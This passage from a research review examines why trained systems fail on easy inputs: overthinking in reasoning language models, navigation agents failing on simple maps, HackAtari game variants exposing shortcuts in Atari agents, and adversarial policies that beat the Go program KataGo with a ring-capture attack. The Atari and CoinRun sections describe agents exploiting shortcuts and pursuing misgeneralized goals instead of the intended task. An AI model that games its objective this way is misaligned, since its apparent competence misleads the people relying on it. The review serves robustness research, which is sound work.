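Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, are language models that write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so that text has a role similar to HRM's latent state. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does little to train a model to stop early, because further text doesn't reduce the reward as long as the final answer is still correct.

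The best-known evidence of overthinking on easy problems comes from Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used four puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so four disks need 15 and eight need 255. The researchers compared R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode with versions that answer without long reasoning. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, and every version failed on the largest ones.

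Shojaee and colleagues also extracted the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed while reasoning and checked each one with a simulator. On simple puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. As the reasoning went on, the proposed solutions tended to become less accurate or fluctuate in puzzles with one to four disks, but became slightly more accurate in those with five to seven.

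There are several reasons for caution about these results:

- A wrong solution in the middle of the reasoning is not a wrong final answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk puzzle, and Shojaee and colleagues themselves describe the extra exploration as wasted computation.
- One of their comparisons gave both versions the same number of tokens and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@k. A version that writes shorter answers gets more attempts. This can't explain everything, because a comparison of ordinary accuracy gave a similar result.
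- The Tower of Hanoi is a famous puzzle, and a model may remember the solution for a few disks. In that case the version without reasoning does well because it already knows the answer.
- The analysis of proposed solutions covers a single model from early 2025.

Another objection is that River Crossing, one of the other puzzles, has no solution for six or more pairs of people if the boat holds only three people. This matters less here because it undermines some of the failures on large puzzles but not the results on small ones.

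### How often the extra reasoning does harm

Reasoning models generate a great deal of unnecessary text. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examined five models on five sets of questions and found that 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer. In an extreme example from *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reasoning model Qwen3-4B used 853 tokens to answer whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger, while GPT-4o, which does not write out long reasoning, used 13. That is only one question, but the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that answers to trivial problems can be tens or even hundreds of times longer for little gain in accuracy.

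Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured how often the extra text spoils an answer. They cut off a model's reasoning after each line and added a sentence that made it answer at once. When at least one cut gave the right answer, they classed the extra text as merely verbose if the full reasoning also ended with the right answer, and as harmful overthinking if it ended with a wrong one. The harmful rate is the share of all questions that showed harmful overthinking.

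The model MM-Eureka had a harmful rate of 5.0% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 11.3% on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with figures. AI2D was much easier for this model, which scored 82.8% on it and 48.2% on MathVerse. The other models with both rates available show the same pattern. The text-only model Qwen3 had a harmful rate of 22.1% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. These models therefore lose correct answers more often on hard questions, whereas HRM lost them on easy grids. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) likewise found that more reasoning neither helped nor harmed on simpler questions about what other people believe.

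Even these rates probably overstate the harm. A model that wavers between several options will by luck give the right one at some point where its reasoning is cut off, and the method then counts the question as solved and then lost. Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation because harmful overthinking was more common on open questions (24% of solved questions) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where lucky guesses are easier. However, the open questions may have been harder.

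Stopping at the first correct answer would remove all of this harm, but it requires knowing the answer. Caldarella and colleagues also tried stopping once the answer had stayed the same for two steps in a row, which a model could do in practice. This cut average length from 17.2 lines to 5.1, but accuracy also fell, from 66.5% to 63.2%, because some answers that had stopped changing were wrong, as with HRM.

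None of these experiments gives a language model the equivalent of a nearly finished Sudoku. The survey mentions the closest behaviour, in which models receive a correct answer, discard it and start reasoning again. To compare language models with HRM, researchers could give them elementary problems with the correct solution filled in and count how often they change it.

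## Navigation and Atari agents in simplified environments

In a maze or video game, each action an agent takes affects what it observes next, whereas a Sudoku network receives the whole puzzle at once. The agent's training distribution therefore depends partly on its own behaviour. For example, an agent that has learned to avoid one part of a maze stops receiving training examples from there.

### Mazes chosen to make an agent fail

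Researchers usually report how often a navigation agent reaches its goal. As with the 15-puzzle, this rate can be close to 100% even if the agent always fails in some rare mazes, which a test on random mazes will probably miss.

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for the mazes in which an agent succeeds least often. Their agents had to find a goal in a 3D maze seen in first person, a kind of task on which such agents had recently matched human performance on average. When the researchers optimized the structure of the maze to expose failures, they found that the agents could completely fail to reach the goal, even in surprisingly simple mazes. DeepMind (2019), the company behind the work, calls this adversarial environment construction and says it can reveal behaviour quite different from what a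 random test set would suggest.

Other agents also failed in these mazes, including some with very different architectures, so chance and a quirk of one network are both unlikely explanations. A search for low success rates can select a maze where one agent did badly by chance, but a second agent would then probably do well there. The agents probably shared some weakness, and the most obvious possible cause is that their training included very few simple mazes. Training new agents with the simple mazes included would test this.

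Tests on simple maps can also show that an agent never learned a skill. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, trained agents on 1,000 random 3D mazes. Reaching the goal earned ten points and sent the agent to a new starting point in the same maze, so the best strategy was to find the goal once, remember where it was and return by the shortest route. They then tested the agents on two very simple maps, each with only two routes to the goal. The agents took the shorter route 50.4% of the time on one map and 42.6% on the other, no better than chance. On the first map, they set off in the direction they were already facing.

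These agents reached the goal, but they were no better at planning routes in complicated mazes than in simple ones. On 100 new mazes, Dhiman and colleagues found no measurable sign that the agents used what they had seen to get back to the goal faster. The simple maps only made the problem easier to see, because a wrong choice is obvious when there are only two routes.

### From mazes to open space

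Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, tested directly what happens when a policy moves from complex maps to simple ones. They simulated a wheeled robot that measures its distance to obstacles with a laser scanner and has about 51 seconds to reach a goal without a collision. Four programs generated the maps:

- open maps with scattered obstacles
- mazes of narrow corridors
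- networks of irregular passages
- tile-based maps that mix open areas, corridors and obstacles

Four policies were each trained on one kind of map, and a fifth was trained on all four kinds. Each training run was repeated with three random seeds, and every policy was tested on 1,000 maps of each kind.

| Training maps | Success on open maps | Success in mazes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open maps | 99.5% | 3.3% |
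| Mazes | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| Irregular passages | 93.6% | 50.9% |
| Tile-based maps | 98.7% | 58.9% |
| All four kinds | 99.1% | 76.7% |

The open maps are easier than the mazes. Jestel and colleagues also tested a simple program that follows a planned route without slowing for obstacles. At 2 metres per second, it reached the goal on 83.4% of the open maps but only 0.8% of the mazes.

On average, the policy trained in mazes did better on open maps than in mazes, as one would expect. However, it still failed on about 15% of the open maps, while the policy trained on open maps failed on only 0.5%. In mazes, the maze-trained policy usually failed by running out of time, and it hit something in only 2.8% of attempts. On open maps, it hit something in 9.4% of attempts, although it had more room to avoid obstacles.

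Jestel and colleagues say the policy failed because it had learned to drive at a speed suited to corridors, so with no walls nearby it overshot the goal and then circled it until time ran out. Circling can explain at most the 6.0% of attempts on open maps that timed out, though driving too fast could also have caused some of the collisions. The policy may have learned to slow down for walls. A goal in a maze always has walls close by, so such a policy would reach it at a manageable speed without learning to brake for the goal itself. Placing a wall just behind the goal on an open map would test this idea.

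Training on all four kinds of map solved the problem. The combined policy succeeded on 99.1% of open maps and did at least as well in mazes as the policy trained only on mazes. It trained for the same total number of steps, so only about a quarter of its training episodes were on open maps. A policy trained only on the tile-based maps succeeded on 98.7% of open maps, presumably because the tile-based maps include open areas. A policy seems to need some experience of open space, but not a training set of mostly easy maps.

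### How HackAtari changes a game

Navigation researchers can generate new maps, but an Atari game is a finished program whose source code is not public. Blüml and colleagues therefore modify the games while they run in an emulator, a program that imitates the Atari 2600 console. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites parts of the working memory (RAM) where the game keeps information such as positions and speeds.

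In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the other. HackAtari makes the opponent stand still in three steps:

1. Find the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. A positive value means that the ball is moving towards the agent.
2. While the value is positive, replace the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so that its paddle stays where it is.
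3. When the agent returns the ball, stop overwriting the position. The opponent then moves normally until it has hit the ball.

Other edits remove enemies, stop cars or change colours. HackAtari contains more than 224 variants of over 33 games. The main experiments used 32 variants of 17 games, with one to four per game (the paper's text also gives the total as 30, but its list has 32 entries).

Blüml and colleagues tested six agents that learn from screen images. DQN and three methods based on it (C51, MDQN and i-DQN) estimate how much reward each action will bring. PPO and IMPALA directly adjust the policy, the rule for choosing actions. Each agent had trained only on the ordinary games, for 200 million frames per game (about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second).

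The table gives scores on the ordinary game and then on the variant. Agent scores are averages over the middle half of their test games, which reduces the effect of unusually good or bad games. The human scores come from ordinary players with little practice.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
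| Freeway: cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
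| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Star Gunner: mountains removed | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

### Pong and the opponent's paddle

In Pong, the opponent's paddle moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. This rule makes the opponent's position a usable shortcut, and ordinary play doesn't penalize an agent for relying on it.

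Delfosse and colleagues showed in 2024 that agents trained on Pong can learn to estimate the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. This shortcut is hard to detect with methods that highlight which parts of the screen affect an agent's decisions. For a PPO agent, these methods highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a sensible player, but don't reveal how the agent uses the opponent's paddle. A variant in which the opponent stops following the ball separates the paddle's position from the ball's.

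Five of the six agents, which had scored between 5 and 20 on the ordinary game, scored between −13 and −18 on the variant. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so a score of −15 means losing 21–6. A player that presses buttons at random scores about −20.6.

Pong provides the strongest evidence for a shortcut in these experiments. The variant changes only how the opponent's paddle moves in relation to the ball, which is what the shortcut depends on. The screen shows the same ball and paddles as before, with nothing added. The variant should also be easier, because the opponent stands still for part of every rally and has less time to get into position.

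Some agents relied on the shortcut less, if at all. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, which is within the measurement uncertainty. Two versions of PPO that saw simplified images of the objects without the background fell from 18 to 12 and from 19 to 12, but still won comfortably. An agent trained on the ordinary game can therefore learn the shortcut without having to depend on it.

The low scores are failures more by the agents' own standards than by human ones. The human players also averaged −15 on ordinary Pong, and they averaged −12 on the variant, so the agents went from far above a beginner's level to slightly below it.

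### Freeway with stopped cars

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken up the screen across ten lanes of traffic and earns a point for each crossing. A collision with a car knocks the chicken back. HackAtari stops every car and moves some of them to set positions, which makes crossing trivial. People's scores rose from 18 crossings to 36.

DQN, C51 and i-DQN scored 0, and MDQN averaged less than one crossing, compared with 34 in normal traffic. PPO fell from 31 to 8, with widely varying results. IMPALA was the only agent to improve, by a small amount.

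Blüml and colleagues also tested a version with the cars stopped in other positions, apparently at the edge of the screen. On that version, C51 scored 34, PPO 39 and MDQN 40, all higher than in normal traffic. IMPALA, which had done well on the first version, fell to 11.

An agent that makes 40 crossings with the cars parked in one place can clearly still cross a road, even if it makes almost none with them parked in another. Perhaps the agents had learned to wait whenever a car was close. This works in normal traffic because the car soon drives on, but an agent beside a parked car would wait forever. This could explain the scores of 0 and the recovery when the cars were further away. It can't explain IMPALA's results, which went in the opposite direction, so other details of the picture must matter too.

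The Freeway results also show that testing one variant per game is not enough to judge robustness. IMPALA looks robust and MDQN looks very fragile in the stop-all-cars version used in the human study, but the other version suggests the reverse.

### Kangaroo without enemies

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. The player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. Removing the monkeys and coconuts makes the way to the joey safe. In this version, people scored about five times as much as in the ordinary game, but each of the six agents averaged fewer than 100 points, down from between 6,244 and 14,269.

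Blüml and colleagues think the agents had learned to prioritize fighting enemies over rescuing the joey. If so, the simplification removed what the agents were pursuing. In Pong, by contrast, the agents had the same task but lost a cue for how to do it.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to play the game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, often without collecting the coin. The paper says that the agent's capability generalized but its goal did not. Moving the coin doesn't necessarily make the level easier, but the distinction between capability and goal also applies to easier levels.

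A score near 0 in Kangaroo could mean that the agents cannot find their way up when the screen looks so different, or that they can climb but have no tendency to go to the joey. Recording their movements would help distinguish these explanations, as would starting the agents at different heights, which HackAtari can do.

Removing enemies can also remove most of the ways to score, in which case a lower score is a poor measure of skill. This is less of a concern in Kangaroo, because people scored more on the variant. In Seaquest, a submarine game, people's average also rose from 2,626 to 12,192 when HackAtari disabled the enemies, while three of the agents scored 0.

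### How far the results extend

IMPALA was the most robust of the six agents overall. Blüml and colleagues report that its performance nevertheless fell by more than 50% on 10 of the 15 games in the human study. They measure the change as

change = [(V − R_V) − (G − R_G)] / |G − R_G|,

where G and V are the agent's scores on the ordinary game and the variant, and R_G and R_V are the scores of a player that acts at random. Subtracting the random scores means that an agent gets no credit for points that anyone would earn.

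The published averages show nine clear falls of this size. The tenth appears to be Bowling, where IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62. The formula counts this as a fall because the random player's score rose more, from 63 to 90. IMPALA scored below the random player on both versions, so this result is hardly evidence of lost competence. Nine out of 15 is still a poor result, but a percentage change can be misleading when an agent was weak to begin with.

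IMPALA failed on particular games but still averaged above expert human level across all 32 variants. The average uses a scale on which random play scores 0 and an expert's score on the ordinary game is 1, so IMPALA's large scores on some games can offset complete failure on others.

Some simplifications greatly improved agents' scores, though the same change can help one agent and hurt another. When HackAtari made the flying enemies in Star Gunner stand still, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106, but PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244.

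### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

An agent that learns from pixels first has to work out which patches of colour are the ball, the cars or its own character. Object-centric agents get help with this, either from images that mark where the objects are or from lists of the objects and their positions. SCoBots, one of these designs, chooses its actions with decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests on the objects' properties.

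Object-centric agents are less sensitive to colour changes than an ordinary PPO agent. In Boxing, the ordinary agent's score fell from 99 to −1 when its boxer was changed to red. One object-centric agent scored 96 with either colour, and another fell from 94 to 80. All three learned with PPO, so the ordinary agent's failure probably came from how it recognized the boxer rather than from poor tactics.

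Changes to the rules or to the behaviour of other characters were harder for the object-centric agents. SCoBots lost less than 30% of its performance on nine of the 15 games. Its overall drop was about 20%, the smallest of any agent. Yet none of the object-centric agents scored any points in Kangaroo without enemies. On the version of Freeway that people played, three of the six object-centric agents scored 0 and one improved from 30 crossings to 41.

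Giving an agent the objects' positions therefore removes one cause of failure but leaves others. In Pong, a list of object positions still includes the opponent's paddle, so a policy can still use the paddle as a shortcut. The list also doesn't specify whether a policy should pursue the monkeys or the joey.

### Whether the variants are really easier

To check that people do no worse on the variants, Blüml and colleagues recruited players online for 15 of the games, with one variant of each. Of the 160 people who completed the study, 128 remained in the analysis, or eight or nine per game. The rest were excluded for reasons such as having stopped playing or having technical problems. One passage in the main text gives 134 instead of 128, but 128 appears elsewhere in the main text and in the appendix, and it matches the exclusions.

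Each person practised the ordinary game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the variant for 15 minutes. Average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

Everyone played the ordinary game first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. This matters little in Freeway, where the average doubled and the uncertainty ranges are far apart (12 to 22 crossings before, 32 to 39 after). In Pong, the rise from −15 to −12 is small enough that practice could account for it, so the argument that the game became easier has to rest mainly on the change to the opponent. A second group that played the ordinary game twice would have shown how much people improve with practice alone.

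In Asterix, people's average score rose from 1,358 to 20,384 when the player's character changed to Obelix. But the random player's average also rose, from 219 to 2,063, which suggests that each success was worth far more points. If people's scores had risen by the same factor, their average would have been about 12,800 without any improvement in play. Subtracting the random player's score doesn't correct for this, because the scoring change multiplies a good player's points too.

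Several variants, including the shifted shields in Space Invaders, change the game without making it easier. Turning a boxer red, for instance, leaves the fight the same. These changes are useful tests of whether an agent depends on exact colours or positions, but a collapse in Boxing is more like an image classifier's failure on an unfamiliar picture than a failure on an easier task. Blüml and colleagues partly acknowledge this difference by plotting variants designed as simplifications separately from those where they expected little or no improvement.

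Ms. Pac-Man doesn't meet Blüml and colleagues' definition. People's average score fell from 997 to 674 in the new maze, although the ranges overlap so much that the size of the fall is very uncertain. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired, since most had started to do worse before the maze changed. They also suggest that people had learned a safe route that did not work in the new maze, which would be a human version of the agents' problem. Most agents did much worse than people in relative terms. PPO lost about 98% of its advantage over random play, while people lost about 37%. But this is evidence about adapting to a different maze, not an easier one.

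### From a lower score to a shortcut

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. They argue that the agent must have been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons, since added difficulty can't explain a lower score on an easier game.

However, explanations other than a shortcut remain. An agent could track the ball correctly in ordinary play and still fail because the changed screen produces unfamiliar activity in its network. It could also have learned to pursue something that the variant removes, as may have happened in Kangaroo. Only Pong has a known cue, an explanation of why the cue works in training, and a variant that changes little else. In Frostbite, every agent's score collapsed when the ice floes stood still in a line, but the scores alone aren't enough to identify a cue.

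Another objection is that the agents had no reason to learn anything else, because each trained on one fixed game. If a Pong agent can earn as much reward by watching the opponent as by watching the ball, reinforcement learning does not favor watching the ball.

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) examines the opposite case, in which agents train in an easier environment than the one they are tested in. It compares agents trained with and without noise on simple versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, testing both groups with noise. In several cases, the agents trained without noise did better. They tended to do worse when they had not explored the same combinations of situation and action as the other agents. When exploration was similar, they did as well or better. These results are evidence that performance depends on which situations an agent meets in training,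 as well as how hard they are.

Most of these agents stored a separate value for each combination of situation and action in a table, so they learned nothing about combinations they had never tried. The importance of exploration is therefore unsurprising. A neural network can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, so broad exploration matters less. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the gap in difficulty between training and test as the main cause of failure. Bono and colleagues found that agents could handle a harder test if they had encountered the relevant situations in training. The maze-trained robot had trouble with an easier test that lacked the corridors it was used to.

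Blüml and colleagues reply to the objection about incentives that the people in their study, like the agents, practised only the ordinary game, yet most did as well or better on the variant. Something about how people learn a game makes their skill carry over, and the agents lack it. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people bring knowledge of objects, physical movement and other players' intentions, and argue that researchers should build more of this knowledge into agents.

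That reply shows that people and agents differ in what they can do after playing the same game, but it doesn't isolate the cause. People come to Freeway knowing that a parked car won't hit them, while an agent that starts from scratch has only seen cars move. People also kept learning during their 15 minutes with the variant, but the agents did not. Some players may have had direct help, since the sample instructions for Freeway state that all the cars are stopped. It would be fairer to compare people's first attempts at a variant with the agents' attempts, and to test agents that had already learned many other games.

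Whether an agent that relies on a shortcut has learned the game depends partly on what counts as the task, but experiments can test how easily it could learn to do without the shortcut. HackAtari's variants run about as fast as the ordinary games, so researchers could train a Pong agent against both kinds of opponent and then test it against a third kind it had never met. If it succeeded only against the two training opponents, it might have learned a separate response to each. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may similarly overfit to HackAtari's particular changes if it becomes popular, and they recommend keeping some variants out of training for testing.

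## Go and chess programs that mishandle weak opponents and won positions

Unlike the Atari agents, which each trained on one fixed game, Go and chess programs usually train against copies of themselves that improve as they do. A program that makes a mistake its copies can exploit soon loses games, but this training can still leave easy ways to beat it. KataGo, a Go program trained this way, plays far better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent that beats KataGo in more than 97% of games, even though that opponent loses to amateurs.

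### Self-play and tree search

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. For any position, the policy head gives each possible next move a probability, and the value head estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses both to build a tree of possible continuations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It adds one position at a time, and on its own turns it follows the move c with the highest value of

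V(c) + α · π(c) · √N / (1 + n(c)).

Here V(c) is the average estimated chance of winning after the move, π(c) is the policy head's probability for it, n(c) is the number of positions already examined after it, and N is the total for all moves. The constant α controls how strongly the search favours moves it has examined little. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. After searching, the program usually plays the move it has examined most. Researchers measure search in visits per move, roughly the number of positions examined.

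In self-play, the program plays both sides. Training adjusts the policy head to match the results of the search and the value head to predict the winner, and the improved network plays the next games. The two sides are always about equally strong, so a strong player almost never meets a weak one. Both sides play weakly early in training, but *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) explains that KataGo trains on a moving window of recent games, so the early games gradually drop out. Odd positions are also rare, even simple ones, because neither side tends to choose the moves that lead to them.

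### Training an opponent to beat one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such gaps by training adversarial policies, which are opponents that learn to beat one particular agent rather than to play well in general. Their adversary starts with a random network, plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it searches, it predicts KataGo's replies by running KataGo's own network on positions of its choice. It never reads or changes that network's parameters, and in the game it can only place stones or pass. A random network would lose every game against the full program, so training began with early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts such trained adversaries with a search over game settings.

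When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of their games by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them, but the computer rules in these games removed enemy stones only from inside groups that could not be captured even if their owner passed every turn. KataGo could therefore lose the points for territory that contained a few hopeless enemy stones. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%, but it won 1.2% of the games. KataGo had trained on these rules, so this was a real error, but human scoring would probably have given it many of the games. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost every game.

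An earlier KataGo network, taken from about a quarter of the way through its training, played without search and lost every game to a program that placed stones at random. This is the clearest case of losing to an easy opponent, but it was also easy to fix. A search of only four visits per move made the network much harder to beat, and the ban on early passing stopped the losses to random play altogether.

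Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with the ban in place. Training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo's network. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It also won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

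### The cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group by occupying all the empty points next to it, which are called its liberties. The second adversary wins by capturing a large group in the shape of a ring. An expert on the team described one typical game in detail:

1. **Bait.** The adversary plays poorly from the start, and KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. On move 20, the adversary begins a small group in one quarter of the board that looks dead by normal standards.
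2. **Ring.** KataGo surrounds this group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. **Encirclement.** From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. This takes more than 100 moves.
4. **Capture.** Until move 189, KataGo can still save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. It plays elsewhere, and after move 189 the ring has no escape.

In most such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the end. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring. The expert thought even someone who had played Go for a few months might find the saving move.

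People can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer assistance, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Since a human can carry out the attack, it probably does not depend on an exact sequence of moves, or on a numerical accident like the tiny changes that fool image classifiers.

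### Why the program misjudges rings

David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggests that the network passes information around the ring without detecting when that information returns to a point it has already covered. The network would then count the same liberties several times and greatly overestimate the ring's safety.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape matters by changing the colour or position of one or two stones to break the ring, while keeping the outcome and the best moves the same. Many KataGo networks still evaluated the original and altered boards very differently. Activity in a few parts of the network also differed strongly between the two boards, but not when the researchers made a similar change to a ring that was already broken. The ring shape therefore seems to cause the misjudgement, although these tests don't show that the network counts liberties twice.

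### In what sense the opponent is easier

The adversary is a weak player. A novice on the research team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On a public server, it played over 2,300 games and reached about 17 kyu, a novice rank. The critical positions are also easy for people. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can defend against the cyclic attacks virtually every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring.

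The positions are much harder when measured by search effort. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five critical positions, and it chose a losing move in all five. More search helped against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had gone wrong with 1,600. But the final adversary had trained against opponents that searched more, and its traps took longer to close when it beat KataGo at ten million visits.

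The adversary also came from a long search for KataGo's weaknesses, so the 97.3% is not how often KataGo loses to ordinary weak players. Ring positions are very rare in normal play, and Go players had used KataGo for years without discovering the attack. The adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had not trained against. In the 15-puzzle, by contrast, anyone could have found the failure by trying a nearly solved board.

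A stronger network is not always less vulnerable to attack. As the adversary improved against later versions of KataGo playing without search, it began to lose more often to a much earlier version. The researchers think the early version made more defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the threatened group.

### Ladders and other simple patterns

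Go programs also misread some simple patterns without an adversary searching for them. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board. Each player has only one useful move at a time, and the result depends on whether the group runs into the edge, an enemy stone or a friendly one. Ladders are often the first tactic beginners learn, but Wang and colleagues report that programs still get them wrong with thousands of visits per move. KataGo avoids the problem because Wu added a conventional routine that works out ladders and passes the result to the network. A similar routine counts liberties.

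A ladder can last for dozens of moves, but people can follow it easily, mainly because the pattern repeats. Go programs don't necessarily benefit from that repetition. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), reports that a standard network correctly recognized ladders in human games only 59% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also built an artificial board on which Black can always win by connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the time. The researchers suggest that the rule is simple, but the game is long and a single mistake loses it. If Black had to reply correctly 50 times, an error rate of 1% per reply would produce about as many losses. If this explanation is right, the failure is more like miscounting the words in a long paragraph,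 where each step is easy but there are many of them, than like failing on a nearly finished Sudoku.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

Adding rings to the training data is the obvious remedy. After an earlier version of the attack became public, Wu selected positions from the adversary's games, and from December 2022 about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from them. By May 2023, the original adversary won only about 6% of games against KataGo without search and none of 400 against KataGo with search.

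The improvement did not last once researchers trained the adversary further. Wang and colleagues, and later Tseng and colleagues, produced new adversaries for successive KataGo networks:

| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022, before training on rings | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
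| December 2023 | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |

The rise from 47% to 75% shows that more than a year of training on rings had not removed KataGo's weakness. It doesn't mean that KataGo became less robust, because each row has a different adversary and some adversaries trained for longer than others. The new attacks still used rings, but varied their shapes and sizes in ways that hardly matter to a person.

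Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. It gets KataGo to give away two stones when the rule against repeating a position prevents it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

The next defence used nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With at least a little search, the final version of KataGo could usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the final adversary still won 59% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move and 42% at 65,536. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defended program, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence seems to have made it harder to find attacks that work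 against a program with more search. It also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, where the defended version lost 66% of its games against the 2022 network it had started from.

KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what they have in common. The Sudoku network stopped failing after Ren and Liu added simplified copies of its puzzles, but they did not then search for new easy grids that would defeat it. KataGo's first defence would have looked just as complete if it had not been tested against retrained adversaries.

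### Whether the network design or self-play is to blame

KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable mostly use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network could learn to judge groups by a local rule that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues tested whether this explains the vulnerability by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. A retrained adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so the failure does not require a convolutional network.

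Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may never explore such positions. However, results from Ju and colleagues suggest that self-play isn't necessary either. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players and tested them on 24 games from the cyclic adversary. The attack had a 70% probability of success against the purely convolutional network and 24% against the one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Rings are also uncommon in human games, so seeing too few of them in training could explain both studies' results. It can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo remained vulnerable after seeing many rings in training. The design of the network also seems to affect how easily it learns about them.

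### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results are a poor guide to KataGo's current robustness. In 2026, KataGo released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the new networks give significantly stronger analysis and misread complicated fights less often, at about the same speed.

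Greater strength alone is weak evidence that the 2026 networks can resist the attack, since KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the attack succeeded. The 2024 transformer result is also inconclusive, because that program was weaker and had no special training on rings. The 2026 networks may benefit from both a better design and years of added ring positions. A proper test would require training a new adversary against them, because KataGo had learned to beat the original adversary by 2023 but was still vulnerable to later ones.

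### Why a program may not finish a won game

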